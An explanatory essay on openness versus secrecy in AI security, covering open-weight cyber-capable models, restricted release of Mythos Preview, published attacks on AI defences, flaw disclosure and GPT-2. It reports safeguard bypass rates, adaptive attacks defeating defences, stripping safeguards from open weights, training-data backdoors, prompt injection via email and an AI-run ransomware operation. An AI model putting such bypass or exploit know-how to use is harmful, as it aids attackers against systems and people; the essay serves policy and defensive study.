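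GLM-5.2 was useful partly because its safeguards are lax. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to continue with any of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit. A closed model with stricter safeguards may refuse to help an investigator who pastes in an intruder's commands, because it can't easily tell the two apart. GLM-5.2 is less likely to refuse, which helps intruders as much as investigators.

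The case has become an argument about openness in general. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems able to stop one such attack could fend off millions more. He isn't a neutral judge, since Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The incident does show that closed models' refusals can hinder defenders during an emergency. Developers could also solve this by approving defenders in advance for versions that refuse less, but a company that applies only after a break-in may be too late.

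### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find software flaws. The company considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time it gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders, calling it an "open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects with its models for free. It also acknowledged that once the weights were public, it couldn't control how people changed or used them.

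Even on the more hopeful of Commey's assumptions, a two-week defender-first window would give defenders only about a 9% chance of finishing in time. By contrast, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered while they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. But defenders had some earlier warning, because Project Glasswing began in April and its partners had used Mythos Preview for more than four months when Z.ai released the weights.

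Whether that head start had ended depends on how capable GLM-5.3 is. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a warning that Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to figures repeated in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's own tests gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. This is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. A newer Anthropic model scored 78%.

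GLM-5.3 performs less well in long attacks. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of the Claude models they tested. They accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and the comparison makes Anthropic's products look better. The exact percentages may not matter much, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

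Epoch AI carried out the most realistic test, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). GLM-5.3 attacked the whole Firefox browser, whereas Anthropic's June study had covered only one part of it, without the browser's other defences. Using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, the model built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer. This worked against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

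The $1,000 doesn't include the cost of the work leading up to the attacks. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on its Firefox research, which included building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and didn't break in. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed another, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

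The researchers used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it. Any of those companies, including Z.ai, could have stopped them, but none did. Control over a model is of little use if nobody exercises it. The study recommends releasing fixes faster and keeping them private until they are ready. It makes no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

### Evidence of harm so far

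Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI who thinks people have exaggerated the dangers of open models, wrote on 6 October that he saw little sign that much had changed since GLM-5.3's weights became public over a month earlier. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but that the release would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump in risk.

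His evidence is weaker than it looks. By September, defenders had spent months repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and a release in April would have come before those repairs. The quiet month may therefore be partly due to the delay. Attackers also need time to put a new tool to use. The absence of attacks publicly blamed on GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that none happened, because when attackers run a model on their own machines, the developer has no records that would connect an attack to it.

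The PHP flaws and other serious disclosures came later that month, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He also points out that an exploit like the one in Epoch AI's Firefox attack is only one step, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. The PHP flaws aren't good evidence against open models, since OpenAI and a firm working with its restricted models reported them.

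Reports of actual misuse suggest that attackers mostly use AI to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed misuse reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers rarely used AI models for new kinds of attack. They also mention the first documented case of an AI model carrying out an entire ransomware operation, in July 2026. They judge that the short-term effect favours attackers, but they base this more on an argument about costs than on measurement. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase by mid-September in attacks that used previously unknown flaws. He guesses that criminals still profit enough from flaws that are years old.

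The clearest sign of harm came in November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

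Attackers do use open models, and attacks by people using AI have increased, but the claim that open models caused the increase is an inference. The timing fits, since Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. However, resold access could explain some of the attacks instead, and nobody has published a count of how many involved GLM-5.3 or any other model. If most attackers are exploiting old flaws, an older and cheaper model may suit them just as well, and AISI's prices may be a better measure of the danger than its estimate of the lag.

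None of this shows what would have happened if Z.ai had kept its weights private, or whether the next developer should release its own. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, attackers could already download GLM-5.3, so they gained at most what the new model could do that GLM-5.3 couldn't, which may have been little. But every later developer can also argue that its release adds little, and many small gains could eventually give attackers a far more capable model than they have now.

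## Publishing AI safety research

A developer that keeps its model's weights private still has to decide whether to publish how the model's safeguards work and how they fail. Computer security researchers had a similar argument about papers that describe new attacks. Hall and colleagues write that these papers used to be controversial but are now common at security conferences, partly because they teach other designers what to avoid. Researchers expect authors to add something beyond the attack, such as a fix or a general lesson, and to warn the system's maker before publishing.

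### Image defences that outsiders broke

The longest record of published attacks on AI comes from programs that recognise images. Researchers have known since about 2013 that changes to a picture too small for people to notice can make a program mistake a dog for a cat. They call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Many papers proposed defences and reported good results, but researchers had often tested these defences only against older attacks that weren't designed to get around them.

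*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from papers that a leading AI conference had accepted that year. All nine papers claimed that their defence would resist an attacker who had the model's weights and knew how the defence worked, but did not know the random choices that some of the defences made while running. Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that the attacker knows how the system works.

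Seven of the nine defences had the same weakness. Attackers usually calculate which small changes to a picture will most increase the program's error. These seven defences made that calculation misleading but did little to make the program harder to fool, and their own designers had not realised this. When the three researchers adapted their attacks, they defeated six of the defences completely and one partly. With four of the defences, each tested on its own, the programs then got none of the altered pictures right.

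Adversarial training, which trains a program on altered pictures until it classifies them correctly, held up better. The better of the two versions in the study still got 47% of the altered pictures right.

The share of defences whose creators tried to break them before publishing rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether the newer defences were any stronger. They chose 13 and got past every one using only published techniques. The code for each defence was public, or its authors supplied it on request. Tramèr and his colleagues contacted all the authors before publishing. One group didn't reply, and the others accepted that the attacks worked.

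Earlier attack papers described the attack that finally worked but not how the researchers had found it or what they had tried first. Tramèr and his colleagues suspected that this led readers to reuse old attacks without knowing how to adapt them, so their 2020 paper explains the reasoning behind each attack. If they are right, publishing only the final attack can give others false confidence in their own tests.

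*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that outsiders eventually got past more than 50 published defences. Researchers responded by setting up public leaderboards that test defences in the same way. The leaderboards exclude some kinds of defence whose obscurity makes them too hard to evaluate.

All this is good evidence that publication exposes bad defences, but much weaker evidence that it leads to good ones. Cryptographers ended up with AES, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that image researchers still have no defence that is practical, reliable and backed by mathematical guarantees. Adversarial training works poorly for large models, protects mainly against the kinds of alteration used in training, and makes programs worse at recognising ordinary pictures. Still, without the published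 attacks, companies might have installed and trusted the broken defences.

Defences for language models have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that none of 12 held against attackers who adapted to them. *Position* (2025) argues that the field is worse off than when it studied pictures, because the problems are now less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. For example, people disagree more about which chatbot answers are harmful than about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. Publishing a defence is also less useful if hardly anyone can test it. *Adversarial Alignment* argues that attacking a large language model takes so much computing power that many outsiders won't be able to check other people's defences, or won't bother.

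### What open models have taught people about closed ones

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on fully transparent language models, whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. It finds that researchers learned much of what is known about the weaknesses of language models by studying open-weight models, and then applied it to closed ones. Developers of closed models have therefore benefited from openness they don't practise.

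Developers can also share tools for studying and protecting models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in 2024. One of its examples is Gemma Scope, a published set of tools for examining what happens inside Google's Gemma 2 models. It also cites two staff members of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, who wrote that most security specialists think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway.

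Sharing safeguards also saves work. Closed models usually come with filters, but a company that builds a product on an open model may have to find or write its own. A small company could install a published filter that others have already tested. François and colleagues say that developers are duplicating each other's safety tools, which often don't work together. Although François and colleagues support openness, they admit that defences are still limited against malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI system reads.

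Attackers can use much of the same research. Zingg and colleagues cite cases where attacks developed on an open model also worked on other models, including unrelated ones. They found some evidence that attackers do better with access to a model's safeguards. Knowing how a developer filters its training data may also help someone slip harmful documents past the filter. This is a particular worry for open models, which have few other lasting safeguards.

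Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours attackers, mainly because developers have no quick and reliable way to repair a language model. They base this judgement on other people's experiments and expect it to need revising as the technology changes. Their conclusion doesn't imply that researchers should stop publishing attacks on open models, because attackers can download the same models and do the same research, although many of them lack the skill.

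### Hiding whether a model has a defence

The strongest experimental evidence for secrecy again comes from image recognition. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tried nine attacks on 181 models, some of which had defences against altered pictures. The attacker in the study has no access to the target model, so he prepares the altered pictures on a stand-in model of his own and hopes they will fool the target too.

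Attackers generally did better when the stand-in matched the target in having or lacking a defence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, undefended targets got an average of 77% of pictures wrong when the attacker used an undefended stand-in, but 27% when the attacker used a typical defended one. For defended targets, the averages were 15% with an undefended stand-in and 21% with a typical defended one. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, a set of larger and more varied pictures, but the differences were smaller. An attacker therefore gains something from learning whether the target has a defence.

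Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate how much an attacker gains from transparency by comparing two games. In a Nash game, the attacker and the defender each choose a model without knowing what the other has chosen. In a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. If the attacker does better in the Stackelberg game, the difference is the attacker's gain from transparency. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that the target model got wrong under one of the nine attacks.

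| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended stand-in | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended stand-in | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces that the model is defended can expect 36.41% errors, because the attacker will choose a defended stand-in. Saying nothing doesn't help if the defender always uses a defended model, since the attacker can guess that. To gain anything, the defender has to be unpredictable, which means sometimes using an undefended model. If the chance of that is *q*, the attacker does equally well with either stand-in when

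58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*).

This gives a *q* of about 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. Hiding the choice has saved the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Transparency weakened protection in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and picture set, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. But real attackers can choose among attacks, and when Fenaux and colleagues allowed for this, the loss fell to zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Secrecy therefore added very little protection compared with the defence itself, which cut the error rate under the most effective ImageNet attack from about 71% to 36%.

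The secret in this game is also very limited. The defender could publish the code for both models and announce that it uses the undefended one 21.5% of the time, and the attacker still couldn't do better than 36.07%, because both stand-ins give the same result on average. Transparency hurts the defender in the study only because a transparent defender must announce which model it chose, and can't announce the odds while hiding the outcome. The hidden outcome works like a key because it is random and easy to change. The result therefore fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well and doesn't support relying on a secret design.

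The secret would also be hard to keep. The study assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt, but someone who could send the target a few test pictures might soon work out which kind of model it was. A company might also struggle to explain to customers why it had deliberately left a fifth of its systems without the defence. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that switching between several defences could work much better than switching one on and off, but they didn't test this.

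The paper treats its result as a sign of a wider conflict between transparency and security, while accepting that people often consider obscurity insufficient on its own. The experiment depended on openness, since nearly all its defended models came from a public collection. It also showed that earlier research, which had tested these attacks only with undefended stand-in models, had understated the damage to defended models by a factor of up to 3.73. On CIFAR-10, the best attack added 4.61 percentage points to a defended model's error rate with an undefended stand-in, but 17.19 with a defended one.

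### MIRI's policy of not publishing

Some safety researchers worry less about helping people attack today's models than about helping developers build more powerful ones. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to keep very advanced AI under control, announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

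MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explains the worry with two analogies. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, which makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. MIRI would want to share a safety idea like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to developing programs that can. A better theory of how to control AI might similarly help people build stronger AI, and MIRI thought it would be very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea it had found.

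MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own work. Its researchers reported that they avoided thinking about some ideas because publishing them might be dangerous, and that they thought more freely in closed sessions. They would also spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who seemed to benefit little from the explanations. MIRI admitted that some of its fears had looked "paranoid or silly" afterwards, but thought it helpful to be able to share an idea internally before deciding whether it was dangerous.

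MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful outside criticism and show donors that its work deserved their money. Outside researchers would also lose the benefit of its ideas. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, as saying that the experiment would generate data for the community about the consequences of such a step.

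Two years later, MIRI reported in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that its main secret project had "largely failed". The project had tried to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to control than today's methods. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, didn't know whether it had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default, but it published some, including a mathematical framework for thinking about agents.

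MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research, according to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. In 2024 it parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which had worked on the older theoretical problems, for reasons given in *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter*. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a commenter asked what the withheld projects had been and how much they had cost. A MIRI employee replied that the commenter had somewhat overestimated how much work MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear wasn't why MIRI didn't publish full lists of its results and spending.

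The data Clark hoped for has mostly not appeared. MIRI's project may have failed because secrecy kept critics away, or because the problem was too hard. Plenty of published research fails too, but other people can then see what the researchers tried and avoid repeating it, or notice a mistake that can be corrected. They can't do either with MIRI's project, and they can't judge whether the withheld ideas were ever dangerous.

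### Tests that end up in the training data

Safety researchers also publish benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes a benchmark's answers, the model may have memorised them. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of the software that people use to test AI models, lists such memorisation among the well-documented problems that make test results unreliable.

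Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on some subject and has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 questions in a test. It will get those 30 right and about 42 of the other 70, for a score of about 72%. If it had memorised all 100 answers, its score would not measure its ability at all. A misleading score can be more dangerous on a safety test, because a model that has learned to give the approved answers may still behave badly in situations the test doesn't cover.

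Keeping the whole test private prevents this but creates other problems. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* also lists wrong reference answers, which can change how models rank, and missing details about how researchers ran a test, which prevent others from repeating it. Outsiders can find such mistakes only if they can see the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, keep the other questions private, and replace those from time to time. The private questions are more like a key than a design, although writing good new questions takes much more work than choosing a new password.

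Zingg and colleagues point out that if a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it for the questions in a test. With a closed model, users can't tell whether a high score comes from ability or from training on the answers.

### Flaws without a fix

Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix may mainly help attackers. Locksmiths made this complaint about Blaze's paper on master keys. Many flaws in language models may also be unfixable, at least for now.

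Programmers can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but nobody knows which of a language model's billions of weights to change to fix a flaw. Developers can train the model further to remove a bad behaviour, but Zingg and colleagues report that this is unreliable and sometimes only hides the flaw better. Retraining the model from scratch would be more reliable, but it is too expensive to do every time someone finds a flaw. Even a model trained on entirely harmless text could still produce something harmful, because it generates new text rather than just repeating its training data.

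Checking a language model is also harder than checking software. People can often rebuild a program from its source code and confirm that the result matches the one they downloaded. They can't do this with a language model, even if its developer has published everything. Training costs too much to repeat, and repeating it with the same data and code would almost certainly produce different weights. A few malicious documents in the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, and the dataset is far too large to inspect thoroughly. Zingg and colleagues therefore conclude that users of a fully transparent model still have to trust its developer to a large extent.

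Many flaws in language models also appear only some of the time. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one out of every 1,000 answers to a certain kind of question. A researcher who asks 100 such questions has less than a 10% chance of seeing the problem, and would have to ask about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. But if users ask a million of these questions a day, about 1,000 people will get the bad advice. For the same reason, a developer who gets 100 good answers after a repair has learned very little about whether the repair worked.

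Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix may still protect people who can change how they use the model. For example, a hospital that learns its AI assistant will sometimes obey instructions hidden in an email can stop the assistant from opening patients' records. To do this, the hospital needs to know that the flaw exists and roughly how serious it is, but it doesn't need a working attack. Publication does much less for people at risk from somebody else's use of the model, because they can't restrict that use. The case for withholding the details is therefore stronger for flaws that help users do harm than for flaws that put users in danger.

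Even if the developer of a closed model has no fix, advance notice gives it time to filter requests or watch for accounts that exploit the flaw. Advance notice is less useful to the developer of an open-weight model.

### Reporting flaws to AI developers

There are established ways to warn software makers about a flaw before publishing it, but the arrangements for AI are much less developed. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises proposals from a paper with 34 authors, including specialists in AI, law and security. It says that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems don't report them, or tell only one developer when the flaw affects several developers' systems.

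One reason is fear of legal trouble. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and these bans can cover ordinary safety testing. Longpre and Appel want companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for testing. This would remove an obstacle, but only if the company writes reasonable rules. Hall and colleagues found that unclear and inconsistent policies left AI researchers at risk.

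Longpre and Appel also propose a standard form for reports. The researcher would identify the system, the time of the test, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which of the company's policies it violates. For harmful answers, the report would also include statistics on how often they appear, so that the company can tell a common failure from a rare one. Many companies offer only an email address for reports. Longpre and Appel recommend a system that accepts anonymous reports and lets researchers track them. Some companies already pay rewards for finding security flaws, and Longpre and Appel suggest extending these rewards to safety problems such as harmful advice.

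The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher who found a flaw in an AI model would send one report to the center, which would pass it on to everyone who might need to act, including developers, app makers, companies that host models and government agencies. This would help because a flaw in one model is often present in others, and a model's developer may not know all the products that use it. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

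This would spare researchers from having to find every affected company, and smaller developers would be less likely to miss a warning. It would also mean that many people knew about a flaw before it was made public. Close to 100 vendors were working under the PHP embargo when news of the flaws leaked early, and a flaw shared by most language models could affect far more. The center could reduce the risk of a leak by telling each recipient only what it needs to know. For example, a company that hosts models may need a filtering rule but not the researcher's full notes.

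Open-weight models are harder to fit into the scheme. The center could privately warn the developer and the main hosting companies, but it couldn't reach everyone who has downloaded a copy without also telling the public. It is also unclear how long the delay should be when nobody has a fix. A software maker that asks for another month can usually say what it will do with the time, but the developer of a language model may be waiting for a research breakthrough, and could keep asking for extensions until someone else discovers the flaw.

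## Announcing and withholding dangerous capabilities

When developers discover that a new model is good at something dangerous, they must decide whether to announce the ability, whether to explain how they produced it, and whether to release the model. They can announce the ability without doing the other two, though arguments about openness often treat the three decisions as one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws, but gave the model to only about 50 organisations.

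### What an announcement gives away

Announcing a dangerous capability can do harm even if the announcement contains nothing an attacker can run. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific data such as the blueprint of a bomb, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. The weights of a dangerous model are a data hazard, and an outline of how to train it is an idea hazard. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

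Even facts that are already public can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary doesn't know which would work best. If a government talks mainly about defending against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon. Silence can have the same effect if somebody notices it. Bostrom writes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. Georgy Flyorov drew that conclusion in 1942, after noticing that American physicists no longer published on fission.

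Bostrom doesn't try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of spreading information, and defenders can also learn from an announcement where to look. Frank Elderson (2026), deputy head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB), cited tools like Mythos in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, when he told a conference in June that the ECB would write to all the banks it supervises. He wanted them to strengthen their systems before attackers had such tools. The banks could start installing patches faster without having the model or knowing anything about how Anthropic had trained it.

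### GPT-2

OpenAI faced the same decisions in February 2019 with GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. Shevlane and Dafoe recount fears that it would be used to mass-produce fake product reviews, fake comments on news articles and fake news. OpenAI announced the model and published a paper explaining how it worked, but released only the smallest of four versions. It withheld the weights of the other three, along with the training data and training code.

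OpenAI released the second version in May and the third in August. That month the two students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. OpenAI released its own largest version on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Some critics of the delay were inconsistent. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. The team considered security through obscurity ineffective, yet for several months it gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team later published one, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers should have access to them for that reason.

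People now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. The lack of evidence of misuse fits that view, but evidence would also be lacking if propagandists found human writers cheap enough, or if nobody could recognise the model's output. Delaying the release gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study how well people and programs could detect the model's text. It couldn't stop anyone with some skill and enough computing power from building a similar model, because OpenAI had already explained the method.

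### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

In March 2026, a badly configured website exposed a draft Anthropic blog post about two weeks before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. After the leak, Anthropic could no longer stay completely silent, although it could still have said very little.

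On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected such models to favour defenders in the end. They compared the models with fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an essential tool of defence. In the short term, the researchers thought attackers could gain the advantage if developers released the new models carelessly.

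According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning. A general release would therefore have greatly helped opportunistic attackers, who, in Commey's analysis, would hardly ever find a substitute for it.

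The launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of usage, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and promised to report within 90 days on what it learned.

It said little about how it had produced the model, except that the ability to hack had come from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for hacking. In Bostrom's terms even this disclosure is a mild idea hazard, since rivals can learn from it that they may get the same ability by continuing their current work.

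Anthropic also withheld the details of most of the flaws, because over 99% of them had no patch yet. To let people check its claims later, it published hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document, and nobody can recover the document from it. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone can then calculate the hash again to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This is a clever way to announce a finding without revealing it, but until the documents were published, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that the flaws were real.

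### Whether Anthropic oversold the danger

Anthropic profits from a reputation for building powerful models, so people had reason to be sceptical of its claims. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that his security company, AISLE, had tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws Anthropic publicised, and that they reproduced much of the same analysis. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, objects that AISLE had told these models which code to read, described the flaw to look for and given them hints. Recognising a flaw with that much help is far easier than finding it in a large program.

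In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport collects more doubts, including a similar test he attributes to the head of Hugging Face. The sentences he quotes nearly match Fort's summary, so he may have counted one test twice. He also repeats a better objection, that the model's much-discussed attack on Firefox worked only with common security features switched off.

Later tests answered that objection fairly well. ExploitBench leaves the usual protections of Chrome's JavaScript engine on, and Mythos Preview still ran its own code in the engine for 21 of 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that no other model did so with the same tools. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network,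 succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stresses that the model couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks on its own.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed all the public evidence and reached a mixed conclusion. On an index of about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models got nearly full marks.

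Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more to find them. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools he had already used. He has since credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw, which he fixed in October, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026).

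Anthropic's early estimate of how serious its findings were also looks too high. In April its outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws. By late May, experts had confirmed a rating of high or critical for only 62% of a much larger sample. (The two checks used different standards, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.)

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes the sceptics' main point, made by Fort, that many cheap models searching everywhere would find more flaws than one very capable model. If he is right, attackers could already find plenty of flaws without Mythos Preview, so defenders needed the warning even more.

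Anthropic seems to have overestimated how long models of this kind would take to become widely available. In May Cheng and colleagues predicted 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about three months later. Lambert has collected predictions of what such a release would mean. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Attacks have increased since the release, but have not so far amounted to a disaster.

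### The defenders Anthropic left out

In May, large American banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found, while banks in the euro area had no access to it. Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Elderson told the euro-area banks their lack of access was no excuse for inaction and made it even more important to act. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. Small American banks had a similar complaint. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had met the heads of the twenty largest banks. Financial Access Initiative's *Financial Inclusion’s Efficiency Is Now Exposure* asks when anybody would invite the community banks and credit unions, or help regulators in poorer countries.

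Anthropic's choice of partners was still a reasonable start, because when Microsoft repairs Windows, a bank in Slovenia gets the same patch as a bank in New York. But Microsoft can't repair software that the Slovenian bank wrote itself. If the bank receives a warning but not the tool, it has to use a weaker one to look for flaws in that software.

To measure what the partners gained, Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms that had access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules had excluded since before the model existed. After the launch, the number of flaws the partners disclosed more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, and the partners took no longer to fix reported flaws. The Chinese firms had their own AI tools, so the difference is the effect of having a better model rather than of having AI.

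Independent researchers, who search other companies' software and often earn a reward for each flaw, didn't get the model either. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Few researchers left the business, and their move to other companies' code may have helped some of the firms that Anthropic left out. But most report so few flaws that the change for each researcher was small, and part of the decline in reports on the partners' code may have begun before the launch.

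Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited stayed about the same. The share can fall because disclosures rise. Before the launch, the partners disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months, or 1.9%. If disclosures rise by two thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1%, although nobody is any safer. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive, and thinks any real drop in attacks would take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed their 2026 exploits before the launch.

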